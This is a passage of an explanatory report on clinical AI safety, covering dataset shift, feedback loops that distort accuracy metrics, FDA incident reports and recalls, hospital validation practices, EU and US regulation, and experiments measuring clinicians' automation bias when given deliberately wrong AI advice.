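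Severe weather caused a temporary shift. During heat waves, storms and floods, the share of missed appointments rose by an average of 5.5 percentage points, and the AUROC fell by as much as 0.084, which would take it from 0.646 to about 0.56. The model could not reliably predict when a usually reliable patient would stay home because of a flood. Retraining on ordinary days would not help much, but staff could rely less on the scores when a storm is forecast.

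Researchers found these failures by analysing the records. For the weather-related failure, they matched the records with an official archive of past events. A log makes this analysis possible, but someone has to think of the right question. Anyone who compares enough subgroups will also find some poor results by chance. Noori and colleagues estimate that MedLog could produce gigabytes to terabytes of data per hospital per day. The records also contain sensitive information about patients and staff. A hospital can save space by keeping only samples or unusual cases, but then it may lose the routine predictions that would reveal a slow decline in performance.

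### When a tool works and its accuracy falls

Accuracy checks compare predictions with what happened. If doctors act on a prediction, they may change what happens.

A clinical AI tool can look worse on a monitoring chart because it helps prevent the outcome it predicts. Suppose a sepsis tool flags 1,000 patients, 300 of whom would develop sepsis without early treatment, so its PPV is 30%. Doctors treat the flagged patients early and prevent 150 of those cases. The measured PPV falls to 15%, and the number of apparent false alarms for each true alert rises from 2.3 to 5.7. If another 200 patients develop sepsis without an alert, the measured sensitivity falls from 60% to 43%.

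*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) calls this a negative feedback loop, in which a model's success makes its measured performance look worse. But a real failure can produce the same numbers. If the hospital's patients had changed so that only 150 of the 1,000 were ever going to develop sepsis, and early treatment did nothing, the PPV would also be 15%.

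Retraining could then undo the benefit. In the new data, patients like these have a 15% risk of sepsis. If the hospital sends alerts only when the risk is at least 20%, the retrained model won't flag them, doctors won't treat them early, and the 150 cases will occur again. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* describes a similar problem in Scotland. While developers were preparing the fourth version of a score for emergency admissions, GPs could already see the third and might act on it.

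### Harmful predictions that come true

A feedback loop can also make a harmful tool look accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example about radiotherapy for patients with end-stage cancer. A hospital that used to treat everyone wants to reduce overtreatment, so it builds a model of six-month survival and treats only the patients with the best predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours have worse survival, so they lose the treatment. But their tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so these are the patients it was helping.

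With invented figures for 100 patients of each kind, and no survival benefit from treatment for those with slow-growing tumours, the result could look like this:

| | Everyone treated | Model decides |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumours, alive at six months | 70 | 70 |
| Fast-growing tumours, alive at six months | 50 | 30 |
| AUROC | 0.60 | 0.70 |

Twenty more patients die, but the AUROC rises because the two groups are now easier to tell apart. In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found that harmful policies could raise the AUROC by more than 0.1 even when treatment effects were not extreme. The AUROC can also fall when patients benefit, as in the sepsis example.

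Monitoring calibration would have given a warning here, since the model predicted 50% survival for the patients with fast-growing tumours and only 30% survived. Calibration would also have worsened in the sepsis example, but there patients did better than predicted. The direction of the error is therefore a useful clue, provided nothing else changed at the same time.

van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, then either it changed no treatment or it changed treatment only where that had no effect on the outcome. They conclude that such a model is useless for treatment decisions. That goes too far, because sparing patients a treatment that doesn't help them is worthwhile even if survival stays the same. But it does mean that a hospital shouldn't take unchanged calibration as proof of success. Staff may be ignoring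 the tool.

The proofs cover a deliberately simple setting, with one yes-or-no characteristic and a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one. Real wards are more complicated, and it isn't known how often harmful predictions of this kind occur.

Retraining can entrench this kind of harm too. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a model that predicts a 9% chance of survival for a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. The hospital offers ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of the lungs, only to patients whose predicted chance is at least 10%. This patient and others like them don't get ECMO and die, and after retraining the model predicts a 0% chance. ECMO may have improved since then, but the hospital has no data on how these patients would do with it.

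### Ways to break the loop

The most reliable remedy is to randomise. If some wards use a tool and others don't, the wards without it show what would have happened anyway. Suppose the 1,000 flagged patients were split evenly between wards with alerts and wards where the scores were hidden. About 150 of the 500 patients without alerts would develop sepsis, compared with 75 of the 500 with alerts. The rate without alerts would show that the tool's PPV was still 30%, and the difference between the groups would show the benefit. In Bern, MedLog is part of a trial of this kind, which compares periods with and without BEACON's alerts and measures deaths within 28 days.

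Balcarcel and colleagues write that formal trials are expensive, can take years and may raise ethical objections, and that the model may be out of date by the end. A hospital can't run one after every update. Fosset and colleagues propose routine monitoring as a compromise, with agreed rules for when a warning sign should lead to a formal trial.

Developers could also build a model that estimates a patient's risk under each treatment. For the radiotherapy patients, it would predict survival with and without radiotherapy, so doctors could see who stood to benefit. Such a model needs detailed data from large randomised trials, or ordinary records that include every important reason why doctors treated some patients and not others. Records seldom include all of these reasons. If doctors withheld treatment from patients who looked frail but didn't record their frailty, the model would overestimate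 the benefit of treatment.

Frequent updating is easier and helps with ordinary drift, but Balcarcel and colleagues find little guidance on how to do it safely. A hospital should at least record what staff did after each alert. If flagged patients did better than predicted, the tool's success is a more plausible explanation when doctors followed most of its recommendations than when they ignored them.

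*Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) describes a CUSUM chart that can be restricted to patients who received standard care, whose outcomes don't include the effect of extra treatment. The chart's false-alarm limits hold if the recorded data explain which patients doctors chose to treat, or if any bias in that choice stays the same over time. A hospital can't fully check either condition, and the second would fail if doctors gradually came to trust the tool more. The chart is also less likely to detect a drop in accuracy when the patients affected by it get extra treatment, because their outcomes are then excluded. If a model flagged 1,000 patients and doctors treated all of them early, the chart would have no data on any of them.

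## Incident reports, recalls and regulators' requirements

A hospital that monitors its own tool may find a fault, but other hospitals with the same software will learn of it only if someone tells them. In the US, staff can report a problem to their hospital's incident system, and the report can then reach the manufacturer, the FDA or a patient-safety organisation. These routes all depend on someone noticing a problem, so they are poorly suited to failures that show no obvious signs.

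### How a fault becomes a report

Suppose a sepsis tool's scores are too low because the laboratory has renamed its lactate test. The tool fails to issue an alert for a patient who should have triggered one, and the patient dies. Before this death can appear in a national record, a nurse or doctor has to suspect the software and file a report. The hospital's safety team then has to trace the low score to the renamed test and tell the manufacturer or the FDA. The manufacturer decides whether the fault calls for a recall, which can mean either correcting the product or withdrawing it.

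If the software gave a low score to a patient who then died of sepsis, the failure would probably go unnoticed and so never be reported. Some patients with sepsis die despite good care, and the ward would have seen only the low score. Neither the nurses nor the safety team would have much reason to check the software.

If someone did find the fault, it would still have to meet the FDA's criteria for a report. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) explain in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* that manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they happened again. The FDA first developed this system for hardware such as stents and hip implants, and it is harder to say when a risk score has malfunctioned. If a tool gives a patient an 80% risk of a disease he doesn't have, the tool may still be right,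 because one in five patients with that score should not have the disease. If it gives 80% to each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, it is badly calibrated, but no single case shows that. The FDA's database collects reports of individual events, so it is not well suited to recording poor calibration or dataset shift.

### What the FDA's database contains

Babic and colleagues linked 943 reports in the MAUDE database to a set of 823 AI devices for the years 2010 to 2023. Two products account for 594 of the reports: a laboratory system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor with a smartphone app. Most AI devices have no reports. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) found reports for only 36 of 691 devices.

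The labels on the reports are unreliable. Reporters classified 857 of the 943 as malfunctions, 84 as injuries and two as deaths, but the details of both deaths gave no indication that the device was responsible. One "injury" involved a false negative from a heart scan analysis, which the company traced to a human analyst. Some glucose monitor "malfunctions" were user errors, such as using expired test strips. A platform for monitoring patients remotely had only two reports, but in both it had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people.

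We can't calculate failure rates from these counts because the database doesn't record how often staff use each device. The date of the event was also missing from 32% of the AI reports, compared with 22% for devices in general, and none of the AI reports gave the event's location. Without a place and a date, an investigator trying to explain a failure can't check whether a hospital had just changed its laboratory equipment.

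A device with no reported incidents isn't necessarily safe. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, searched MAUDE, the FDA's database of device incident reports, and the safety notices that manufacturers had issued in 18 European countries. Of 43 AI devices that manufacturers had recalled, 22 had no matching entry in either source.

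### What manufacturers recall, and when

Three studies of largely overlapping lists of AI devices found similar recall rates. Lin and colleagues found that manufacturers had recalled 40 of 691 devices (5.8%), and Ren and colleagues counted 43 of 903 (4.8%). In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) counted 60 of 950 (6.3%), and those 60 devices had 182 recalls in total.

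In Lee and colleagues' data, 43% of recalls came within a year of clearance, about double the rate reported for all devices that took the same route to market. The median time to recall in Ren and colleagues' study was 458 days. Recalls this early point to faults present at launch. A gradual change in a hospital's patients would take longer to show, and many of the devices are too new for anyone to have seen it.

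Lee and colleagues attribute 109 of the 182 recalls to diagnostic or measurement errors, a broad category that doesn't necessarily mean the AI was faulty. Lin and colleagues give an example for each of their 40 recalled devices, including flipped images, a scan from the wrong patient, a low battery and a probe handle that could crack. One device had low sensitivity that delayed diagnosis and treatment. None of the examples involves a tool that got worse because its patients had changed.

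Hardware explains much of the total. Ren and colleagues found that manufacturers had recalled 12.1% of products that combined software with a physical device, but only 2.1% of software-only products. Software may be safer, or its faults may be harder to notice. Manufacturers can also fix software through an update without calling it a recall, and Lee and colleagues' count excludes those updates.

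#### Whether clinical testing predicts fewer recalls

Lee and colleagues found that devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of recall, after adjusting for the type of company, year of clearance and medical specialty. Ren and colleagues' unadjusted figures show a similar pattern. Manufacturers had recalled 2.6% of devices with a clinical study, 7.8% of those without one and 7.2% of those with no information on whether there was one.

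The difference shrank when Ren and colleagues adjusted for other features, including hardware. For a typical radiology product with hardware, software and no earlier safety reports, they estimated a 4.9% chance of recall within a year without a clinical study and 3.7% with one, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped heavily. They state in their abstract that devices with missing study information were more likely to be recalled, because they had decided that an 80% probability of higher risk was enough to support that claim. But the adjusted hazard ratio was 1.39, with a 95% credible interval from 0.84 to 3.52, which includes no effect.

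Testing may well prevent some recalls, but these studies can't show that it does, because a company that tests its product on patients may also be more careful about everything else. The studies also depend on what companies disclosed, and even a reported clinical study can be hard to judge. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* also found that 43 of 903 devices had been recalled. Of those 43, 13 had a clinical study, but details of the study's design were reported for only four.

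### ECRI starts collecting AI errors

In August 2026 ECRI, a nonprofit patient-safety organisation, extended its Problem Reporting Network to cover errors involving AI. Hospitals and clinicians have used the network since 1972 to report medical device problems, free of charge and in confidence. ECRI's clinical and engineering experts investigate each report and tell the sender what they found. If they find a safety risk, ECRI warns manufacturers, hospitals and regulators.

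The new reporting route is broader than the FDA's because it accepts reports of wrong outputs and near misses as well as injuries. A doctor who catches an invented diagnosis in a draft note can report it even if no patient was harmed. But reporting is voluntary and still depends on someone catching the error, so the network can't show how often tools go wrong.

ECRI also surveyed 124 people, mostly managers responsible for quality, safety, risk or compliance. Over the past year, 31% had encountered an AI output they believed was incorrect or misleading, 34% had not and 35% were unsure. Nine percent said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The survey is too small to give a national rate, but it suggests that even people in these jobs can't always tell whether they have seen an AI error. ECRI ranked AI in diagnosis first and failure to recognise and report harm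 fifth on its 2026 list of patient-safety concerns.

### How many hospitals test their tools

Hospitals' own checks matter a lot if outside bodies seldom hear of silent failures. A 2025 study in *Health Affairs*, led by Paige Nong, found that 61% of US hospitals using predictive models had evaluated them for accuracy on local data and 44% had evaluated them for bias, according to the University of Minnesota. The higher figure of 82% that Chang and colleagues found for accuracy in 2024 includes hospitals that had checked only a few of their models.

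| Hospitals using predictive AI | All or most models, 2023 | All or most models, 2024 | At least a few models, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluated accuracy | 63% | 71% | 82% |
| Evaluated bias | 44% | 57% | 74% |
| Monitored after installation | not asked | 58% | 79% |

The *Health Affairs* figures are close to those in the first column. By that stricter count, testing became more thorough between 2023 and 2024, especially for bias.

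The same ambiguity affects monitoring. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* states that only 58.1% of hospitals monitored their tools in 2024. That figure matches the share that monitored all or most of their tools, and another fifth monitored some.

Between 15% and 21% of hospitals answered "don't know" to each of the 2024 questions, far more than said they did no testing. The respondent was usually the chief information officer or someone in a similar role, so the people running the software in these hospitals may not know whether anyone has checked it. Only about half of hospitals replied to the survey.

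MedTech Dive reported that hospitals that build their own models are more likely to test them. Nong worries that poorer hospitals buy off-the-shelf models that may not suit their patients. These hospitals would benefit most from testing models locally but are the least able to pay for it.

In a smaller 2026 survey of 25 health system executives, 92% said their organisations evaluated outside AI tools before use, but the methods ranged from formal test cases to limited pilots, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Survey: Health System AI Validation Methods Vary Widely*. HIT Consultant (2026) reports that the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, launched a certification for responsible use of AI in June 2026. Its standards include monitoring and validating safety performance, which may make evaluation more consistent.

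#### The origin of the 9% figure

Dolin and colleagues write that only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools include a plan for surveillance after deployment. They cite a review whose preprint is *Health Disparities and Reporting Gaps in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Enabled Medical Devices* (Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues, 2024). The reviewers read the FDA's public summaries for 692 devices and found that 62 summaries (9.0%) contained "a prospective study for post-market surveillance".

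A company could plan to track complaints and accuracy without running a prospective study, and the public summary might not mention either. The 9% is therefore a fair measure of how little a buyer can learn about surveillance from these summaries, but the share of devices with a surveillance plan could be much higher.

### What regulators accept as evidence

Most AI devices reach the US market through the FDA's 510(k) route, including 668 of the 691 that Lin and colleagues studied. The manufacturer has to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, but doesn't have to test it prospectively on people. The older product may have entered the market by comparison with a still older one, so a long chain of devices can rest on little clinical evidence. About a third of AI devices cleared this way trace back to a device without AI.

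Two other routes have stricter requirements. De Novo review is for new kinds of device with low to moderate risk, and premarket approval, the strictest route, is for devices that could cause serious harm. Only 23 of the 691 devices had gone through either route.

Some decision-support software needs no clearance. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that gives recommendations to clinicians is not a medical device if it doesn't analyse images or signals and if the clinician can independently review the basis for each recommendation. Scan-reading software can't qualify for this exemption, but a sepsis score might, depending on how much of its reasoning a doctor can see and check. The exemption is based on the assumption that clinicians won't rely mainly on the software, but automation bias can lead them to do so.

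Makers of exempt software don't have to send the FDA device reports, so its failures may never enter MAUDE. The *Health Affairs* study didn't establish how many of the predictive models hospitals use are medical devices, according to MedTech Dive. Counts of FDA recalls may therefore miss many of the tools used on wards.

#### Planned updates

Retraining a model can correct for dataset shift, but it also changes the product the FDA cleared. A manufacturer can now submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the updates it expects to make, how it will test them and what risks they carry. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those updates without a new application each time. Only 16.7% of 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024 reported such a plan, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*.

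#### European rules

The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to carry out a clinical evaluation before sale and to monitor the device afterwards, a duty that Shanmugam and colleagues describe as continuous. The evaluation doesn't always require a new trial, because manufacturers can sometimes use data from an equivalent device.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for AI in devices that need an outside assessment. Manufacturers must manage risks, check the quality of their training data, build in automatic logging and monitor performance after sale. They must also design the system so that the people overseeing it can stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. Hospitals must keep the system's logs and assign trained staff to oversee it.

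As of late 2026, these duties do not yet bind makers of medical devices. The Act as adopted would apply them from August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to as late as August 2028.

### Whether to demand more evidence before sale

Lee and colleagues want the FDA either to require prospective evaluation or to issue clearances that lapse without confirmatory data. Tinglong Dai, one of the researchers, said in a news release quoted by Optometry Times (2025) that developers have to test tools on real people if the tools are meant for wide use.

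*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* supports the demand for more evidence. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) linked only 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered trials, and only three of those trials had a primary outcome that mattered directly to patients, such as death or serious illness. The researchers argue that companies have little reason to do more, because investors reward clearance and insurers may pay for a cleared device regardless of the evidence on outcomes. If they are right, companies will continue to run few trials voluntarily.

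The count is probably too low. The researchers looked for trial registrations through links in the FDA's summaries, so they could have missed trials that companies or universities started after clearance. They also acknowledge that a lack of published evidence doesn't prove poor oversight, since the FDA does some monitoring that the public can't see.

Opponents of stricter rules argue that such rules would keep useful tools from patients. Suppose a tool would prevent one death in every 2,000 patients, and hospitals would use it on 400,000 patients a year. If a trial delayed it by two years, 400 patients would die whom the tool would have saved. But if the tool caused one extra death in every 2,000 patients, the delay would prevent 400 deaths. Who is right depends largely on which kind of tool is more common, and too few devices have been through outcome trials for either side to say with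 much confidence.

Large companies can afford trials more easily than start-ups, so the firm with the most money could win instead of the one with the best software. A trial also can't detect a laboratory change that happens after it ends, however strict the rules for entering the market.

Clearances that expire would let patients use a tool while its maker gathers evidence, and would put pressure on companies that now have little reason to run trials. This would work only if the FDA were willing to withdraw a product that hospitals had built into their routines.

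Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers report to the FDA every three months on significant changes in their training data, in the conditions where hospitals use the device and in its performance. This would be better suited to silent failure, because a report covering thousands of patients could reveal poor calibration that no individual case would show. But manufacturers would need hospitals to supply the outcomes, and in 2024 about four in ten hospitals with predictive AI could not say that they monitored most of their models.

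## Experiments that give clinicians wrong advice

Monitoring can show a hospital that its tool gave a wrong output, but seldom whether the clinician would have done better without the tool. Researchers measure automation bias through experiments in which they know which advice is wrong, usually because they planted the errors.

Researchers start with cases that have a known answer, such as old mammograms from women whose diagnosis is settled. They alter the AI's output for some of the cases, or invent all of the output, and show it to clinicians without saying which suggestions are false. Then they count how often the clinicians give the same wrong answer as the false suggestion.

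*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, an experiment with trainee doctors, counts any answer that matches the AI's wrong suggestion as automation bias. This is easy to score but overstates the effect, because on a hard case a doctor can make the same mistake as the AI without seeing its suggestion. To find out how many errors the advice causes, researchers also need clinicians to judge the cases without it.

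Researchers divide the mistakes caused by wrong advice into errors of commission, such as ordering a biopsy of harmless tissue because the software marked it, and errors of omission, such as missing a tumour because the software didn't mark it.

### Wrong categories on mammograms

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and rate each on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested category. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

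The last two columns below show the expected accuracy if the AI were right 70% of the time, as in the set of 40, or 95% of the time.

| Readers | Accuracy when AI was right | Accuracy when AI was wrong | Expected, AI right 70% | Expected, AI right 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% | 61.7% | 76.7% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64.4% | 78.5% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71.3% | 80.5% |

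For inexperienced readers and an AI that is right 70% of the time, the sum is:

(0.70 × 79.7) + (0.30 × 19.8) = 61.7

With a 95% accurate AI, the wrong suggestions lower these readers' average by only three points, from 79.7% to 76.7%. A manager would hardly notice this drop, but the readers would misjudge four out of five mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion.

The inexperienced readers also did worse than if they had copied every suggestion, which would have made them 70% accurate in the set of 40. They followed most of the wrong suggestions and rejected about a fifth of the right ones. They were more likely than the other groups to follow the AI when it suggested too high a category, which in practice could mean more needless follow-up tests. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) adds that reading times fell during the experiment for both experienced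 and inexperienced readers. Practice may explain the faster reading, but a hospital that measured only reading time would have seen an improvement.

The experiment can't show whether the AI did more good than harm overall, because nobody read the mammograms without it. Suppose inexperienced readers would score 70% alone. The AI would then have to be right at least 84% of the time to help them:

(70 − 19.8) ÷ (79.7 − 19.8) = 0.84

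If clinicians would score only 60% without the AI, an AI that was right 67% of the time would be good enough. Unaided readings would also have shown how hard it was to read the 12 mammograms that came with wrong suggestions.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* does include unaided readings. Nine readers judged 20 brain scans with and without software that marks aneurysms (bulges in an artery that can burst). When the software had marked something harmless, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in only 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 when they read the same scans without the software. The very experienced readers gave that rating in 19 of 30 with and without the marks. Experience seems to have protected them better than it protected the mammogram readers, although each group's 30 readings came from only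 a few people.

### Cancers that the software left unmarked

Errors of omission may be harder for readers to avoid. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a July 2026 study by Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham. Ten mammogram readers judged 60 examinations alone and, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. The tool's errors were genuine, but the researchers had chosen a set of examinations in which it missed 14 cancers and wrongly marked another 14 examinations.

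On the 14 cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% alone to 39% with the AI, or roughly four or five more missed cancers per reader. Eye-tracking cameras recorded slightly fewer fixations on these images (0.44 per second, down from 0.47) and slightly shorter ones. With changes this small, the readers had clearly not stopped looking. They may have seen the same tissue and judged it less suspicious because the AI had not marked it.

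The AI's false alarms did much less harm. On the examinations it wrongly marked, the readers' specificity rose from 21% without the AI to 39% with it. For example, the AI placed three marks on one normal mammogram, but only two of the ten readers called it suspicious with the AI, compared with six without it. The highest suspicion score on those marks was 35 out of 100, and such a low score may have reassured the readers.

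Chen and colleagues advise vendors to reduce missed cancers first, since readers can dismiss false marks, but to do so without adding marks. This is hard because lowering the threshold normally adds marks. Median reading time was 25 seconds for examinations with no marks and 34 seconds for those with four or more, so a setting that missed fewer cancers could also slow reading.

In ordinary screening, the tool would miss a smaller share of cancers than the 14 out of 40 it missed in this set. If it missed 10%, a 32-point fall in readers' sensitivity on those cancers would lower their overall sensitivity by about 3 points. Their sensitivity on the other 90% would have to rise by about 3.6 points to make up for it.

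### Wrong diagnoses from language models

A reader can check a mark on a scan by inspecting the marked spot. But Sánchez (2026) argues in *Augmentation or erosion?* that checking a language model's fluent written diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching a diagnosis independently.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. In mid-2025, the physicians had 75 minutes to work through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of them received the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. About 70% of the participants consulted the recommendations, according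 to NEJM Clinician.

Physicians given unchanged recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the planted errors scored 73.3%. The raw gap is 11.6 points, but the published difference is 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7) because it is adjusted. An adjusted difference is a statistical model's estimate of what the gap would be if the groups had been alike in certain respects, such as experience or the cases they completed. When it is larger than the raw gap, the lower-scoring group usually had some advantage that made the harm look smaller.

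The average also understates the harm, because only three of the six cases contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the raw gap on the cases with errors was about 23 points.

Qazi and colleagues had no group without AI, so their trial can't show net harm or benefit. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports an earlier trial in Pakistan that did have one. Trained physicians scored 71.4% with a language model and 42.6% with conventional resources alone, and time per case hardly differed (604 and 635 seconds). The two trials tested different physicians, and the cases may not have been equally hard. Comparing their scores therefore doesn't establish that advice with errors in half the cases (73.3%) is far better than no AI advice (42.6%).

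#### A voice assistant's own mistakes

In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with a simulated patient while an AI assistant analysed each conversation. The researchers planted no errors in the assistant's suggested diagnoses, which the doctors could see in 140 randomly chosen consultations. In the other 120, the software produced suggestions but did not display them.

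After adjustment, the correct diagnosis was among the doctor's top three in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. Consultations took 10.7% longer with the assistant.

The assistant's leading suggestion was wrong in 51 of the 140 consultations where doctors could see it. In 29 of the 51 (57%), the doctor's first diagnosis matched the wrong suggestion. That percentage overstates automation bias, because when the assistant was wrong and doctors could not see its suggestion, they still gave a matching diagnosis 40% of the time. At that rate, about 21 of the 29 matches would have occurred without the display. The adjusted difference was 17 points (95% confidence interval −3 to 37), so chance could explain the remaining matches.

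The published counts also show, approximately, how often doctors put the correct diagnosis first:

| | Suggestions hidden | Suggestions shown |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant right | 47 of 73 (64%) | 73 of 89 (82%) |
| Assistant wrong | 14 of 47 (30%) | 6 of 51 (12%) |
| All consultations | 61 of 120 (51%) | 79 of 140 (56%) |

The middle row is the last row minus the first, which assumes that a doctor's correct diagnosis always matched the assistant's when both were right. Overall accuracy rose because the assistant was right more often than wrong. But when it was wrong, doctors who saw its suggestions put the correct diagnosis first less than half as often as doctors who didn't. The counts are small, so the true drop could be much smaller, but a study that reported only the last row would not show the drop at all.

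Other features of the simulation favoured the assistant. The researchers chose difficult cases, and the doctors could not look anything up. At least one author was affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant. With the assistant, doctors did about 8 points worse on the easiest quarter of cases and 44 points better on the hardest quarter. Those figures are unreliable because the researchers ranked difficulty by how doctors had done without the assistant. If a few doctors happened to do badly on a case, the case would look hard and the assistant would look helpful.

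#### When the model's advice changes

Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) show in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* that doctors' willingness to take advice can help them. Fifty US physicians watched a video of an actor describing chest symptoms, answered four questions, and could change each answer after seeing GPT-4's output or consulting it. Accuracy rose from 47% to 65% among physicians who saw a white male actor, and from 63% to 80% among those who saw a Black female actor.

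On the first question, only 12% initially chose the right answer, which was to give aspirin and send the patient to the emergency department. Another 62% chose a stress test within two or three days. Many of them corrected their answer after getting the model's advice in 2023. When the researchers repeated their prompts in May 2024, ChatGPT sometimes recommended the stress test. With that advice, many of the 62% would probably have kept their wrong answer and become more confident in it.

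#### Rejecting advice that is right

Clinicians also lose accuracy by ignoring good advice. Sánchez describes an earlier trial in which 50 physicians scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. In the trial of trained physicians in Pakistan, the model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors using it. Medical Economics reports that about 75% of studies on the subject find that people distrust and override algorithms, and that the effect is strongest among highly trained experts. Doctors therefore need help telling good advice from bad, because making them more suspicious of all advice would replace one kind of error with another.

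### Explanations, timing and training

A doctor who can see why the software reached its answer might notice when the reason is bad. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023) with clinicians at hospitals in 13 US states. Participants read nine written cases of acute respiratory failure, with chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were. Some of the AI predictions they saw came from models the researchers had deliberately biased, and some came with an image showing which parts of the X-ray the model had used.

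Healthcare Dive reports that standard predictions raised clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 percentage points over baseline, or 4.4 with explanations, while biased predictions lowered it by 11.3. Adding explanations to the biased predictions recovered only 2.3 of those points, which could be due to chance. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations showed the biased models relying on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

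These figures suggest that, without explanations, the gain from standard predictions would disappear if about one prediction in five were biased (2.9 ÷ 14.2). With explanations, about one in three would have to be biased (4.4 ÷ 13.4). This assumes that clinicians would react to each prediction the same way however common the biased ones were.

A 2026 study in *European Radiology* found a much larger benefit from explanations. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, Filippo Pesapane's team in Milan had six radiologists read 200 mammograms alone, then with AI, and then with AI and heatmaps. The heatmaps were coloured overlays showing which areas influenced the AI. The researchers had moved 30% of the AI's suggestions up or down by one category. When the AI's advice came first, the radiologists followed wrong suggestions in 36.1% of cases without heatmaps and 17.8% with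 them.

The heatmaps may have helped less than this result suggests. The radiologists saw them in the last session, after reading the same mammograms twice. Sessions were at least a month apart, but the radiologists may still have remembered some images or learned to be wary of the AI. To rule this out, half of the radiologists would have had to see the heatmaps first.

Other results look more like Jabbour's. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of studies of explanation methods, describes a test with 35 neurosurgeons. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with AI, and 88.5% with AI and heatmaps. Of the decisions they changed because of the explanations, 31% changed for the worse. A heatmap shows where the software found its evidence, but the doctor still has to decide whether that evidence means anything.

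Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, studied a model that had done well on its own test images but was right on only 12 of 21 X-ray examinations from a hospital, a clear case of dataset shift. Radiographers and students saw heatmaps and the model's diagnoses. This feedback improved their accuracy except when the AI was wrong and, for students, when the X-ray was abnormal. Participants said they trusted the AI less by the end, which is reasonable for a new tool with no known record.

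#### Making a judgement first

A nudge is a small change in how a choice is presented that leaves every option open. For example, software could hide its advice until the doctor has recorded a diagnosis. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which physicians and laypeople deferred to the AI more when they saw its recommendation before making their own judgement. Among physicians, the effect was particularly strong when they saw a language model's explanation first.

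In Pesapane's study, wrong AI advice led to bad revisions in 33.9% of cases when it appeared after the radiologist's first reading, almost as high as the 36.1% when it came first. The physicians in Goh's study also readily changed their minds after committing to an answer. Recording a first judgement may therefore do little to prevent automation bias, but it helps reviewers detect it, because they can see that the doctor was right before the advice appeared.

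Dratsch suggested other changes that leave the decision with the doctor, including showing the AI's confidence in each output and making users feel accountable for their decisions. His experiment did not test them. Confidence figures would help only if they were well calibrated, and a model affected by dataset shift may report high confidence in wrong outputs.

Qazi's physicians had 20 hours of training and wrong advice still did harm, so training looks insufficient. But Sánchez points out that the trial had no untrained group, so training may still have reduced the harm. Warnings have limits too. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites a chest X-ray experiment in which clinicians followed wrong advice even after being told that the system was unreliable. Sánchez describes another experiment in which wrong advice did similar damage whether physicians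 thought it came from an AI or a human expert. Part of the problem may be how doctors use any second opinion, which better software design alone won't fix.

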